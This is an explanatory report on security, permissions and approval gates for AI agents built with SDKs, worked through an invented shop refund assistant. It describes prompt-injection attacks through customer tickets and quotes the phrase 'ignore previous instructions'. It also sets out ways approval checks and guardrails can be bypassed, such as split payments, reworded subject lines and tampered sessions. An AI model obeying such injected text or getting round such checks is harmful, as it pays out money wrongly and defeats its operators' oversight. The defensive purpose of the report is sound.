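# Security, logging and inventory of AI agents built from libraries and SDKs

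## What is an agent built from a library, and what does its builder supply?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal and ordinary software carries them out. The term has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, published a brief called *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in June 2026. It defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform tasks on a user's behalf.

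Some agents are finished products, such as coding assistants, but many organisations write their own. Their code calls a model through its API (the interface through which a program sends requests to the model), often using a software development kit (SDK) or a framework, which are libraries of ready-made code. The result is an SDK-built agent. Its builder is the person or team that writes and configures it, and its operator is the organisation that runs it.

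A finished agent product usually comes with permission prompts, limits and some record of its actions. In an agent built from an SDK, many of these exist only if the builder writes them or switches them on. Nothing obliges the builder to tell colleagues that the agent exists, and to the rest of the organisation it looks like any other script with a key to a model API.

### The agent loop

A language model produces only text. To let it act, the program sends it the conversation and a list of tools, which are functions the model can request the program to run. The list gives each tool's name, purpose and arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the exchange as a contract. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request containing a function name and the arguments it has chosen. The builder's code runs the function and sends back the result, and the model then requests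 another tool or gives its answer. The model receives a tool's description and result but never its code.

An invented example makes the loop concrete. An online shop has a refund assistant, which two developers in the customer service department wrote in Python with an agent SDK. It starts when a customer's ticket arrives and has four tools. Two fetch data: `read_ticket` and `find_order`. The other two act on the world: `issue_refund` pays money back through the shop's payment provider, and `send_email` writes to customers. The assistant runs on a company server under a single service account, an identity that belongs to a program and not to a person. Stripped to its core, its loop looks like this, with a comment on each line where the builder decides something:

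```
messages = [instructions, task]                  # builder: what the model reads first
tools = [read_ticket, find_order,
         issue_refund, send_email]               # builder: what it may ask for
for turn in range(20):                           # builder: the cap on turns
    reply = call_model(messages, tools)          # builder: which model and settings
    messages.append(reply)
    if not reply.tool_calls: return reply.text   # builder: what counts as finished
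    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        result = run(call) if allowed(call) else "refused"  # builder: check, credentials
        write_log(call, result)                  # builder: what record survives
        messages.append(result)                  # builder: how much the model sees
raise TurnLimitReached                           # builder: what happens to unfinished work
```

Without the cap, the call to `allowed` and the log line, the assistant still reads the ticket, finds the order, pays the refund and writes to the customer. Neither a demonstration nor ordinary functional testing will therefore show that these three parts are missing.

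The stop condition also needs more care than the sketch shows. Each response from Anthropic's API includes a stop reason, and the loop continues while that reason is a tool call. Other stop reasons include a completed answer, a reply that was cut off at its length limit and a refusal by the model. A program that treats all of these as success could close a ticket even though the reply was incomplete.

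With an SDK, the library runs this loop. One round trip, in which the model requests tools and the program returns their results, is a turn. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that the company's SDK runs turns one after another without returning control to the builder's code. The builder therefore controls the run through mechanisms the library provides, such as permission rules, caps on turns or spending, and hooks, which are pieces of the builder's code that the SDK runs at fixed points, such as just before a tool call. The run continues after a refused call. The model receives the rejection as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. If a rule blocks `issue_refund`, the assistant may still use `send_email` to promise the customer a refund.

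### Sessions, handoffs, MCP servers and guardrails

A session is the stored conversation and state that an agent carries from one run to the next. OpenAI's *Running agents* lists four ways to keep it. The application can hold the history, the SDK can save it in storage that the builder controls, or either of two OpenAI services can hold it. The choice determines who holds the shop's customer data and where an investigator would have to look for it. Attackers can also exploit stored sessions. Microsoft's safety guidance for its Agent Framework library equates restoring a session from an untrusted source with accepting untrusted input, because someone who can alter the store could relabel a message so that the model treats it as more trustworthy.

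A handoff passes control from one agent to another, which is then responsible for the reply. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with using agents as tools, where a managing agent calls a specialist but remains responsible for the reply. The refund assistant is a single agent. If the shop later put a general support agent in front of it, the builder would have to choose between the two patterns.

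An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface. Examples in the protocol's documentation include servers for file systems, databases and Slack. The refund assistant reaches the order database through an MCP server. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reports that the protocol's SDKs passed 400 million downloads a month in 2026, four times the earlier level. The figure reflects wide use of the interface, but not the number of agents, because automated builds download the same packages repeatedly. Tools offered through MCP servers may be other people's code, and their output goes straight into the model's context. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool is therefore both malicious software and a channel for false instructions.

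Two kinds of control, guardrails and approval gates, can interrupt an agent's run. A guardrail automatically checks the agent's input, output or tool calls and can stop the run. An approval gate pauses a tool call until a person or a rule allows it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a support agent that cancels orders. The model can still decide that a cancellation is needed, but the run pauses until somebody approves or rejects it.

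Both matter because of prompt injection, in which the model wrongly follows text in a message, document or tool result as an instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the agent, and indirect when the agent picks it up from a web page, file or tool. Anyone who can open a ticket with the shop can try it, for example by complaining about a broken kettle and adding below the complaint that a manager has approved a full refund on all their orders.

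The Frontier Model Forum recommends a test that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2025, called the "lethal trifecta". An agent is at high risk of leaking data if it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally. The refund assistant meets all three conditions through its access to order records, tickets and email. One remedy in the brief is to remove at least one of the three, for instance by allowing email only to approved recipients. For the shop, that could mean allowing email only to the address on the order. This would make it much harder to send one customer's data to a stranger. It would not prevent a false refund, because the trifecta concerns data theft, and an attacker seeking a refund needs only the ticket and `issue_refund`.

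### Four ways to get an agent

When Anthropic opened its models to developers in 2023, its API took a prompt and returned a completion, and developers built everything else, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026). Suppliers have since taken over more and more of that work. An organisation can now get an agent in four ways.

With a bare model API, the supplier provides the model and a message format, and the builder writes the loop. The supplier may still run some tools itself. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, and these operations usually finish before the response reaches the builder's program. The `allowed` check in the sketch therefore could not stop such a call, but the builder can decide beforehand whether to enable the tool.

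With an SDK or framework, a library runs the loop inside the builder's own program. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* describes a library that also includes tools for files and shell commands, along with hooks, permissions and sessions. OpenAI recommends its Agents SDK for cases where the builder's server "owns deployment, tool implementations, state storage, and approval decisions". Some SDKs don't contain the loop, however. Anthropic's Client SDK only gives access to the API and leaves the builder to write the loop. GitHub's *The agent loop* explains that the Copilot SDK passes prompts to the Copilot command-line program, which runs the loop.

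A managed agent platform hosts the loop and keeps the session. Anthropic's version is in beta, and OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced a public beta, open to all developers, that began on September 10. The builder still has code to run. OpenAI's *Architecture* separates the harness (the software that runs the model and tool loop, which OpenAI hosts) from the environment where commands execute and from the builder's application server. On this platform, a custom function such as `issue_refund` would run in the shop's code.

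A finished product, such as Claude Code or Codex, includes the agent loop, standard tools and user interface, and the customer adjusts settings. An agent built on the same supplier's API or SDK does not come with all of the product's protections. OpenAI states that applications built on its Responses API or Agents SDK do not automatically inherit Auto-review, Codex's automatic reviewer, and tells builders to add review and enforcement to their own harness.

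| | Bare model API | SDK or framework | Managed platform | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the loop | Builder | Usually the library supplier | Platform supplier | Product supplier |
| Where the loop runs | Builder's program | Usually the builder's program | Supplier's servers | Supplier's application |
| Who runs the tools | Builder, except tools the supplier hosts | Builder's program, except tools the supplier hosts | Platform, plus the builder for custom functions | Product, plus any connected services |
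| Where the history sits | Builder's choice | Builder's choice | Supplier's servers | Product's own storage |

Anthropic's article on this development lists six things a team must still decide once it has a loop: where the agent runs and how it scales, where its history is stored, where it keeps files, what isolates the code it executes, how it gets credentials, and whether anyone can reconstruct its steps afterwards. The article promotes the managed platform, so Anthropic has reason to emphasize this burden. According to the article, the SDK does cover part of the list, with a file system, saved sessions and an export of monitoring data through OpenTelemetry, an open standard.

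Its most concrete security argument concerns credentials. Agent harnesses often run in the same container as the files they work on, so model-written code runs alongside the organisation's keys, and a prompt injection could lead the model to reveal them. Anthropic's platform keeps the keys in a separate vault. A builder can separate them too, but has to design and maintain the setup.

On Anthropic's managed platform, transcripts stay on Anthropic's servers until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* rules out both its zero-data-retention option and the agreements that US health privacy law requires. An organisation with strict rules on where its data may be stored can therefore have good reasons to keep building its own agents.

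### Who is responsible for what

In a non-binding brief, the Frontier Model Forum treats agent security as a shared responsibility. Model developers should anticipate how people will deploy their models and work on defences against prompt injection. Deployers can isolate the agent's execution environment, give it the least access it needs, watch for unusual behaviour, validate inputs and outputs and, where appropriate, keep audit logs (protected records of who did what). Third parties, such as merchants whose sites an agent visits, may be able to detect how much authority the agent has. Users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant.

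The Forum's account fits an in-house agent imperfectly. It defines developers as those who build "the agent or its underlying system", but describes their role only in terms of models. The shop's two programmers don't train a model, and most of their duties are listed under deployers. The account also omits the brief's user, a customer who writes a ticket. In the account, potential damage grows with the permissions a user has granted, but this customer has granted none. The builder and the operator granted the permissions when they set up the service account.

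The Forum says less about library suppliers than about any other role. It defines them as providers of tools and harnesses that others integrate, and assigns them no tasks. Microsoft says its Agent Framework provides building blocks, and that developers must validate inputs, secure data flows and configure tools. The library does not manage authentication or encryption for outside services. It also sets no limits on message length or request rate, because reasonable limits depend on the case.

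That reasoning is sound for limits, because only the shop knows that a refund of 40 euros is routine and one of 4,000 is not. It is less persuasive for approval, which Microsoft's library also leaves off by default. A supplier can make a tool wait for permission until the builder decides otherwise, without knowing anything about the shop.

For the refund assistant, a workable division would be:

- The model supplier trains the model to resist instructions hidden in tickets, and tells customers how far that training can be trusted.
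- The library supplier makes the loop, hooks and approval mechanism behave as documented, and fixes flaws in them.
- The builder chooses the four tools, checks their arguments, sets the refund ceiling and writes the log.
- The operator limits what the service account can reach, names an owner, watches the agent in use and can switch it off.

The first item cannot replace the other three. Research on prompt injection is still maturing, and the Forum advises against relying on detection alone. It recommends limits outside the model's reasoning that no text in the conversation can override. In the shop, that means a maximum refund set in the code of `issue_refund` or at the payment provider. An instruction to the model to be careful with large sums would not qualify as such a limit.

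## Which security properties are left to the builder?

A refund limit in the code of `issue_refund` is one of several protections that no library can supply ready-made. Microsoft's guidance for Agent Framework is unusually explicit about the others. Microsoft expects the builder to check tool arguments, choose which tools need approval, keep untrusted text out of trusted messages, handle the model's output carefully, protect stored sessions and limit resources. The builder must also arrange authentication and encryption for outside services, such as the shop's order database.

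### Tool arguments

Microsoft advises builders to treat the arguments that the model chooses like a stranger's input to a web service:

- Compare values with a list of known good ones, instead of searching for known bad patterns.
- Enforce types, ranges and maximum lengths.
- Resolve a file path fully before checking that it lies in an allowed directory.
- Pass values to a database as parameters, never by pasting them into the query text.

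Without such checks, anyone who can influence the model can influence whatever the tool can access. An SDK catches only errors in a tool call's format. OpenAI's library raises an error if the model returns a call in malformed JSON, the structured text format that such calls use, but it would not catch a correctly formatted request to refund 4,000 euros on a 40-euro kettle.

Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, written for the company's Agent Development Kit (ADK), distinguishes a tool's arguments, which the model sets, from its context, which the developer can set. The tool can then check the arguments against the context. In the invented code below, the model supplies the order number, amount and recipient, while the customer's identity comes from the shop's login system:

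```
def issue_refund(order_id, cents, recipient, context):
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[0-9]{8}", str(order_id)):
        return "refused: malformed order number"
    with orders.lock(order_id) as order:        # no other refund can run meanwhile
        if order is None or order.customer != context.customer:
            return "refused: not this customer's order"
        if type(cents) is not int or not 0 < cents <= order.paid - order.refunded:
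            return "refused: invalid amount"
        if cents > 20_000:
            return "refused: above the 200-euro ceiling"
        if recipient != order.payment_method:
            return "refused: not the original payment method"
        return payments.refund(order, cents)    # also updates order.refunded
```

| Call that the model makes | Result |
|---|---|
| An order number that contains database commands | Refused: it is not eight digits |
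| A refund on another customer's order | Refused: the accounts differ |
| 4,000 euros on a 40-euro order | Refused: the order cost less |
| A second full refund on the same order | Refused: nothing is left to refund |
| A refund to a stranger's card | Refused: the customer paid with a different card |
| A full refund for a kettle that works | Paid |
| A refund for a customer who wanted an exchange | Paid |
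| Full refunds on all of a customer's own orders | Paid for every order of up to 200 euros |

The last row is the attack from the broken-kettle ticket, in which the customer claims that a manager has approved refunds on everything. Each call names the right customer, a possible amount and the original card. The code cannot distinguish it from an honest request because it checks requests against the shop's records, which do not show whether a complaint is true. The shop could require a logged return from the warehouse, set a daily total per customer or send such cases to a person. It could also remove the recipient from the arguments and always refund the original card, so that the model cannot get the recipient wrong.

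These checks belong in or next to the tool. In OpenAI's SDK, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the shop put a general support agent in front of the refund assistant, the refund assistant's input guardrails would no longer run. OpenAI therefore advises builders to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

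Instructions and text filters are poor substitutes. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) describe an attacker with a $149 order who tells a demonstration refund agent to pay $10,000. They also caution against relying on a rule in the system prompt (the builder's standing instructions to the model) because a model update can change the rule's effect.

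The article also includes a filter that searches messages for suspicious phrases, but it would miss the article's own example attack. The filter looks for "ignore previous instructions" and "10,000.00", whereas the attacker writes "Ignore all previous instructions" and "$10,000". Another rule blocks changes to the orders table unless the command contains the text "149.00". That would stop a simple $10,000 update, but not one that also mentioned 149.00 elsewhere. Comparing the amount as a number with the order record avoids both problems.

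### Approval for risky tools

If nobody turns on approval for a refund tool in Agent Framework, a shop may not discover a wrong refund until it checks its accounts. To decide which tools need approval, Microsoft recommends considering whether a tool has side effects, handles sensitive data, does something irreversible or affects many records at once.

`issue_refund` and `send_email` clearly warrant human approval. By Microsoft's criteria, `find_order` does too, because it returns personal data. But requiring approval for every lookup would interrupt an employee on every ticket, and people who approve hundreds of routine requests tend to stop reading them. Restricting `find_order` to the ticket holder's own orders would protect the data with fewer interruptions.

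In Agent Framework, the approval setting belongs to the tool, not the agent. The tool therefore behaves the same way wherever a builder uses it, as Chaganti points out in *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework*. A second team that reused the shop's refund tool would also get the approval gate.

A confirmation gate can also depend on the amount in the call. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* contains a reimbursement tool that asks for confirmation only above 1,000. Splitting a large payment into smaller ones, such as four reimbursements of 999, would avoid this check, so the builder should also track a running total.

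One example in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* requires approval for an email only if the subject line contains the word "refund". This condition is weak because the model writes the subject line, so an attacker can avoid approval by injecting an instruction to use different wording. A sound condition tests what the action will do, such as how much money it pays out, rather than how the model describes it.

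### Trusted and untrusted messages

Every message sent to a model has a role, which affects how much authority the model gives the message. Microsoft assigns the highest trust to the system role, which holds the builder's instructions, and warns that system messages must never contain untrusted input. It classes user messages, tool results and the model's own earlier replies as untrusted.

A builder can break this separation with one line of code. If the refund assistant's program pastes the ticket into the instructions, the customer's text gains the builder's authority. Agent Framework makes this accident less likely by assigning the user role to text without a stated role. However, add-ons that supply history or background information can insert messages with any role, including system, and Microsoft tells builders to attach only add-ons they trust.

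Correct roles do not stop indirect injection, because the model still reads the ticket. Microsoft offers a firmer defence in FIDES, an optional component that labels data and enforces rules before sensitive tools run. In Microsoft's example, an assistant sorts issue reports on GitHub. FIDES blocks the assistant's tool for writing files once untrusted text has entered the context, or requests approval instead if a setting is turned on. In the shop, every refund begins with a customer's ticket, so the same rule and setting would send every refund to a person. FIDES is therefore better suited to agents that read untrusted text only occasionally.

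When a long conversation nearly fills the context, the Claude Agent SDK replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may not survive. For example, a refund ceiling stated only in the opening message could be lost. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a project file that the SDK includes in every request.

### Model output

Microsoft also treats the model's replies as untrusted, because they may be wrong, reflect injected instructions or contain harmful code. The danger depends on where the builder's program sends them. If the program puts an unchecked reply into a web page, a database query or a command line, the model can in effect write code for that system.

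Google describes how this can leak data through a browser. An injected instruction makes the model include an image in its answer, with private information in the image's web address. When the browser fetches the image, it sends that information to the attacker's server. If the shop displayed the assistant's draft replies on a staff dashboard, an employee opening the page would be enough to trigger the leak. The rule that restricts email to the address on the order would not prevent it.

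Google's remedy is to escape the text, converting it so that the browser displays markup as characters instead of running it. Escaping does not prevent factual errors, such as the assistant telling a customer that a refund is on its way when the tool has refused it. The program can prevent this error by taking the refund status from the payment provider's response and inserting it into a fixed template.

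### Stored sessions

A restored session is untrusted input because the model cannot independently verify who wrote each stored message. If an intruder changed a message's role from user to system, a customer's earlier demand for refunds on all their orders would reach the model as an instruction from the builder. The intruder could also insert a false tool result reporting a manager's approval.

Sometimes an attacker does not need access to the store. Cloudflare has a library for storing agent conversations, and the sample code in its *Sessions* saves a message posted by a client, including the role the client assigned. Cloudflare tells builders to validate messages first in a real application. It also provides an option that removes server-only fields from client messages, but the builder has to list those fields. A safer program would set the role of every customer message to "user", regardless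 of what the client sent.

While OpenAI's SDK waits for an approval, the builder can save the paused run's state in a file, database or queue. OpenAI explains that, besides the conversation, this state includes approval decisions and the application's own context data, so builders should avoid keeping secrets in the context data. If the SDK finds a stored approval for a call, it proceeds without asking, so an attacker who could change the saved state might add an approval that nobody gave.

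The checks inside `issue_refund` would still run after the program resumed. That also helps if an employee approves a request days later, after a colleague has already refunded the order.

Microsoft recommends access controls and encryption for stored sessions. OpenAI provides an optional wrapper that encrypts stored sessions and makes old entries expire. It uses Fernet, an encryption scheme that also detects altered data, so an intruder without the key could not change a message's role unnoticed. The wrapper does not protect against false messages saved by the program itself. Builders also need to know where copies of sessions are kept. The Claude Agent SDK can copy transcripts to a store of the builder's choice, but it still writes them to the local disk first.

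### Limits on length, rate, steps and cost

Agent Framework leaves it to the builder to reject overlong input, cap the length of replies through the model's settings and limit how many requests each customer can make. Without these limits, one very long ticket could overflow the model's context, and a script that kept opening tickets could run up a large bill.

The agent loop needs its own cap, and suppliers' defaults differ widely. OpenAI's SDK stops a run after 10 turns. In May 2026 OpenAI added an option to switch the limit off but kept the default. Google's ADK allows 500 model calls per run, according to *Runtime Configuration*. A turn normally involves one model call, so Google's cap is about fifty times as high. The Claude Agent SDK offers caps on turns and spending but applies neither by default. Anthropic nevertheless calls a budget "a good default for production agents".

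An agent with a cap on turns can still issue many refunds, because the model can request several tool calls in one turn. Ten turns could contain thirty refunds. LangChain, an open-source agent framework, offers an optional limit on tool calls that controls this more directly. The builder can apply it to one named tool, for a single run or a whole conversation, and could allow one call to `issue_refund` per run.

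The builder must also decide what happens when a run reaches its limit. OpenAI's SDK raises an error unless the builder supplies a handler that returns a prepared answer. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user whose runs ended with this error could not retrieve the output, even though the agent seemed to have completed some of the work. At the shop, a run could end this way after paying a refund but before recording the ticket as resolved, and a retry could then pay the customer twice. The code above would stop a second full refund, but not a second partial one.

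### The defaults compared

In the table below, "available" means the builder must switch the protection on or write its rule. A dash means the supplier pages cited in this section give no default. The entries cover tools the builder has written. The OpenAI row combines guidance from November 2026 with the turn limit confirmed in May. OpenAI released the latest version of its Python library, 0.26.0, on November 24 (OpenAI, 2026). The LangChain row includes LangGraph, the lower-level library on which LangChain's agents run. LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware* has offered approval for chosen tools since version 1.0. Middleware is code that the framework runs between the steps of the loop.

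| Kit and date of documentation | Automatic check before a tool runs | Approval before a tool runs | Cap on turns or calls | Encryption of stored sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare API loop | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (June 2026) | Available (FIDES) | Available | — | Absent |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (November 2026) | Available (tool guardrails) | Available | On by default (10 turns) | Available |
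| Claude Agent SDK (September 2026) | Available (hooks) | On by default, except for tools the builder has allowed | Available | — |
| LangChain/LangGraph (version 1.0 onwards) | Available (middleware) | Available | Available (tool calls) | — |
| Google ADK (2026) | Available (callbacks) | Available (experimental) | On by default (500 model calls) | — |

The Claude Agent SDK has the strictest default for approval. In its default mode, a call to a tool that the builder has not allowed goes to an approval function written by the builder, and the SDK refuses the call if no such function exists. But a builder can easily lose this protection, because tools on the allowed list run without approval. For example, a builder who lists `issue_refund` to get a demonstration working has removed the approval check for that tool.

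### Permissive or safe defaults?

Microsoft says that reasonable limits depend on the case, and there is also a practical argument for permissive approval settings. An agent that handles tickets at night may have nobody available to approve its actions, so compulsory approval would stall it, and frustrated builders might disable approval altogether. Strict caps can also interrupt legitimate work, as the complaint on OpenAI's forum illustrates.

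Other suppliers have nevertheless chosen safer defaults for steps and approval. OpenAI and Google know no more about the shop than Microsoft does, yet both set a finite cap on steps that the builder can raise. Anthropic's SDK refuses any unlisted tool, whatever the tool does. Builders also usually notice a cap that is too low during testing, because it causes an error, whereas a missing cap or approval gate causes no trouble until an attack or a runaway loop.

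Google is similarly cautious about how people give approval. *Interface RunConfig*, part of Google's reference for the TypeScript version of ADK, lists two approval options that are off by default. One lets a message from another agent system answer an approval request. Google leaves it off because that system could otherwise approve a dangerous call on the human operator's behalf. The other accepts a plain "yes" in the conversation as approval. Google leaves it off so that an ordinary chat message isn't accidentally treated as a security decision. If the refund assistant chatted directly with customers, this option could let a customer approve their own refund.

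None of the suppliers backs its defaults with incident figures, so the choice rests on reasoning about how agents fail. That reasoning supports safe defaults wherever a library can set them without information about the business. For example, a library can cap the number of steps, detect altered sessions, and refuse to load a tool until the builder has declared whether it needs approval. The shop's developers would need to add one line for each of their four tools, and they would still have to choose the 200-euro ceiling themselves.

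## How is a tool call allowed or refused, and where do builders get it wrong?

An SDK can apply several checks to one tool call, and an early check can allow or refuse the call before a later one runs. In many of the mistakes that suppliers warn about, the builder writes a sound check that never runs because an earlier one has already allowed or refused the call.

### The order of checks in the Claude Agent SDK

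Claude Code, the program underneath the Claude Agent SDK, takes each tool call through up to six steps. Anthropic describes them in documentation that covers releases up to 2.1.302:

1. Hooks run first. A `PreToolUse` hook, which runs just before a tool call, can refuse the call or pass it on. Even if the hook returns "allow", steps 2 and 3 still apply.
2. Deny rules refuse every call they match. The builder puts them in `disallowed_tools` or in a settings file.
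3. Ask rules, also from a settings file, send a matching call directly to the callback in step 6.
4. The permission mode is a general setting for the session. The `bypassPermissions` mode approves nearly every call that gets this far, and `acceptEdits` approves changes to files in the working directory. In `auto` mode, a classifier model reviews riskier actions. In the `default` and `dontAsk` modes, the call moves on.
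5. Allow rules approve the calls they match. The list `allowed_tools` belongs to this step.
6. The `canUseTool` callback, the builder's own approval function, decides about any remaining call, for instance by asking an employee. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code skips the callback and refuses the call.

Deny rules come before every step that can approve a call, so neither a permissive mode nor a faulty hook can override them. The callback comes last, so it is the easiest check to bypass by accident.

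### Checks that never run

If the shop's developers list `issue_refund` in `allowed_tools`, step 5 approves every refund and their callback never runs. The TypeScript SDK prints a warning when bypass mode or a plain tool name in the allowed list keeps a callback from running. The warning does not stop the program, and allow rules in settings files do not trigger it.

The developers can fix this by removing `issue_refund` from the list. If they want the check to cover approved calls too, they can move it into a `PreToolUse` hook.

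The name `allowed_tools` is also misleading because the setting lists only the tools that need no further approval, not every tool the agent may use. In `bypassPermissions` mode, unlisted tools run as well. In Anthropic's example, the builder lists only the tool for reading files, but the agent can still write files and run shell commands. To block particular tools in this mode, the builder has to name them in `disallowed_tools`.

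For an agent that runs unattended, Anthropic recommends combining the allowed list with `dontAsk`, which refuses any call that would otherwise prompt for permission. Calls that never needed permission still run, including read-only shell commands and file reads inside the working directory. To remove such a tool, a builder must put its name in `disallowed_tools`.

Subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task, inherit `bypassPermissions` from the main session, even though their instructions may differ and their behaviour may be less constrained. If the main session runs in `default` or `dontAsk` mode, a subagent uses the mode that the builder sets for it, but since release 2.1.267 Claude Code has ignored that setting if it is `bypassPermissions`. The best fix is therefore to keep the main session out of bypass mode. If that is impossible, builders can use deny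 rules and hooks, which still apply to the subagents' calls.

Hooks can also fail to run. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* explains that a hook's matcher selects calls by tool name alone, so a check on the amount of a refund has to be inside the hook. The matcher also needs the tool's full name. If `issue_refund` comes from an MCP server that the builder has named `shop`, its full name is `mcp__shop__issue_refund`, and a hook for plain `issue_refund` will not run.

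A hook can also return an asynchronous response, which lets the agent continue without waiting. This is useful for logging, but the hook then cannot block anything. An ordinary `PreToolUse` hook stops the call if it times out. The default limit is 600 seconds, so a hook that waits for an employee to answer a chat message will block the refund if no answer arrives within ten minutes. For longer waits, the hook can return "defer", which ends the turn and lets the program resume the call later.

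### The refund assistant under two configurations

In this invented configuration, the refund assistant may read tickets and orders freely, and an employee decides about everything else:

```
options = ClaudeAgentOptions(
    mcp_servers={"shop": shop_tools},
    allowed_tools=["mcp__shop__read_ticket", "mcp__shop__find_order"],
    can_use_tool=ask_employee,
    permission_mode="default",    # second configuration: "bypassPermissions"
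)
```

The second configuration differs by one word. A developer might change it to get through a demonstration without interruptions.

| Tool | `default` | `bypassPermissions` |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Runs (allow rule, step 5) | Runs (mode, step 4) |
| `find_order` | Runs (allow rule, step 5) | Runs (mode, step 4) |
| `issue_refund` | Waits for an employee (step 6) | Runs (mode, step 4) |
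| `send_email` | Waits for an employee (step 6) | Runs (mode, step 4) |
| Built-in shell, for a command that changes data | Waits for an employee (step 6) | Runs, with a few exceptions such as deleting critical folders |

The last row is easy to overlook because the SDK supplies that tool and nobody at the shop wrote it. A deny rule for the shell would remove the tool under either configuration.

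If the shop had to keep bypass mode, ask rules for `issue_refund` and `send_email` would still send calls to either tool to the employee. The rules only work if the SDK loads the settings file that contains them. It does this by default, but a builder who sets the setting sources explicitly has to include the project source. The TypeScript SDK also lets a builder mark a custom tool as `always_ask`, but bypass mode can still approve calls to that tool before the callback runs.

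At night, when no employee is available, `dontAsk` would let the assistant read tickets and look up orders while refusing refunds and emails.

### Approvals and guardrails in OpenAI's SDK

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, approval rules are set on the tool, and the SDK checks them just before the tool runs. If a call needs a decision and doesn't have one yet, the SDK holds it back and pauses the run at the end of the turn. This applies to the whole run, including agents that take over through a handoff and agents used as tools. The shop could therefore put a general support agent in front of the refund assistant without losing the approval gate on `issue_refund`.

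The pause comes at the end of the turn, so other calls in that turn may already have run. If a turn includes both a refund and an email, and only the refund needs approval, the customer may receive an email confirming a refund that an employee then rejects.

The approver can also approve a tool for the rest of the run. If an employee does this for a legitimate 20-euro refund, later calls to `issue_refund` in that run go through without another approval request, whatever the amount.

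Unlike an approval, an input guardrail may not report until after a tool has run. OpenAI's *Guardrails* states that an input guardrail starts at the same time as the agent by default, to save time. In the shop, the assistant might pay the refund two seconds before a guardrail recognises the false claim about a manager's approval and stops the run. Setting `run_in_parallel` to false makes the agent wait for the guardrail.

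An output guardrail checks the agent's final answer after every tool has finished. It can stop a harmful reply from reaching the customer, but it cannot prevent a refund that a tool has already issued.

Tool guardrails run immediately before and after a tool and can reject the call, but they apply only to functions that the builder has defined as tools. The Python version of *Guardrails* lists exclusions including handoffs, hosted tools such as web search, tools from hosted MCP servers, and the built-in tools for running shell commands and changing files. Approval covers more, since OpenAI offers it for shell commands, file patches, and both local and hosted MCP servers.

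A guardrail can also be wrong. One of OpenAI's JavaScript examples is meant to block requests for maths homework, but its condition is inverted, so it blocks everything except those requests. Testing it with one message that should pass and one that should be blocked would reveal the error.

### Pausing a run in LangGraph

LangChain's approval middleware uses a list named `interrupt_on`. According to LangChain, any tool missing from the list runs without approval. If the shop's developers later added a tool for issuing gift vouchers but forgot to add it to the list, the assistant could issue vouchers without asking anyone.

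The middleware has two modes. By default, it pauses after the model's reply and before any requested tools run. In the newer per-call mode, each listed tool pauses separately, while unlisted ones run immediately. LangChain recommends the per-call mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

A reviewer can approve, edit, reject or respond to a call. "Respond" is for tools that ask a person a question, and the model receives the response as a successful result. If an employee tries to refuse a refund by responding "no, the customer has already had a refund" instead of rejecting the call, the model could treat the refund as completed.

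The builder can add a condition so that only some calls to a tool pause for approval. LangChain evaluates the condition again when the run resumes, and if the condition no longer requires approval, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, if the shop required approval only at night and an employee rejected an overnight refund request the next morning, the assistant would still pay the refund. The condition should depend only on facts that stay the same while the request is waiting, such as the amount.

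Builders can also pause a run anywhere in their own code with LangGraph's `interrupt` function, which waits indefinitely for an answer. It needs a checkpointer, which saves the run's state. LangChain warns that the run resumes from the start of the node (one step of the workflow), not from the line where it paused. An email that the node sends before the pause would go out twice, so actions with side effects belong after the pause.

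The function pauses the run by raising an exception, Python's signal for an error or interruption. If the builder has wrapped the call in code that catches all exceptions, the run doesn't pause, and if the payment comes after that code, the program can pay the refund without approval.

| Check | When it runs | What it covers | Can a tool act first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PreToolUse` hook (Claude) | Before the call | Tools that the matcher selects, including subagents' calls | No, unless the hook is asynchronous |
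| Tool approval (OpenAI) | Before the call | Tools that the builder has marked, in every agent of the run | The marked tool cannot, but others in the same turn may |
| Input guardrail (OpenAI) | Alongside the agent by default | Input to the first agent | Yes, unless the builder makes the guardrail blocking |
| Output guardrail (OpenAI) | After the agent finishes | Answer of the final agent | Yes |
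| Tool guardrail (OpenAI) | Before and after the call | Functions to which the builder has attached it | Not before the input check |
| Approval middleware (LangChain) | After the model's reply, or as each call starts | Tools in `interrupt_on` | Unlisted tools can in per-call mode |

### Rules and classifiers

A rule in code produces the same result for the same call every time, but it applies only to calls that it matches. In the Claude Agent SDK, a deny rule can protect a folder from the file tools and from common shell commands. A script that opens the files itself can still change them, unless the operating system prevents it. A small error can also make a rule useless. For example, path rules for writing files must begin with `Edit`, and a rule that begins with `Write` matches no call.

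A classifier can judge actions that nobody foresaw, but it can't guarantee a correct decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so persuasive text from the agent or a malicious web page can't influence it directly. A fast first stage flags suspicious calls, and a second stage reasons about those before deciding.

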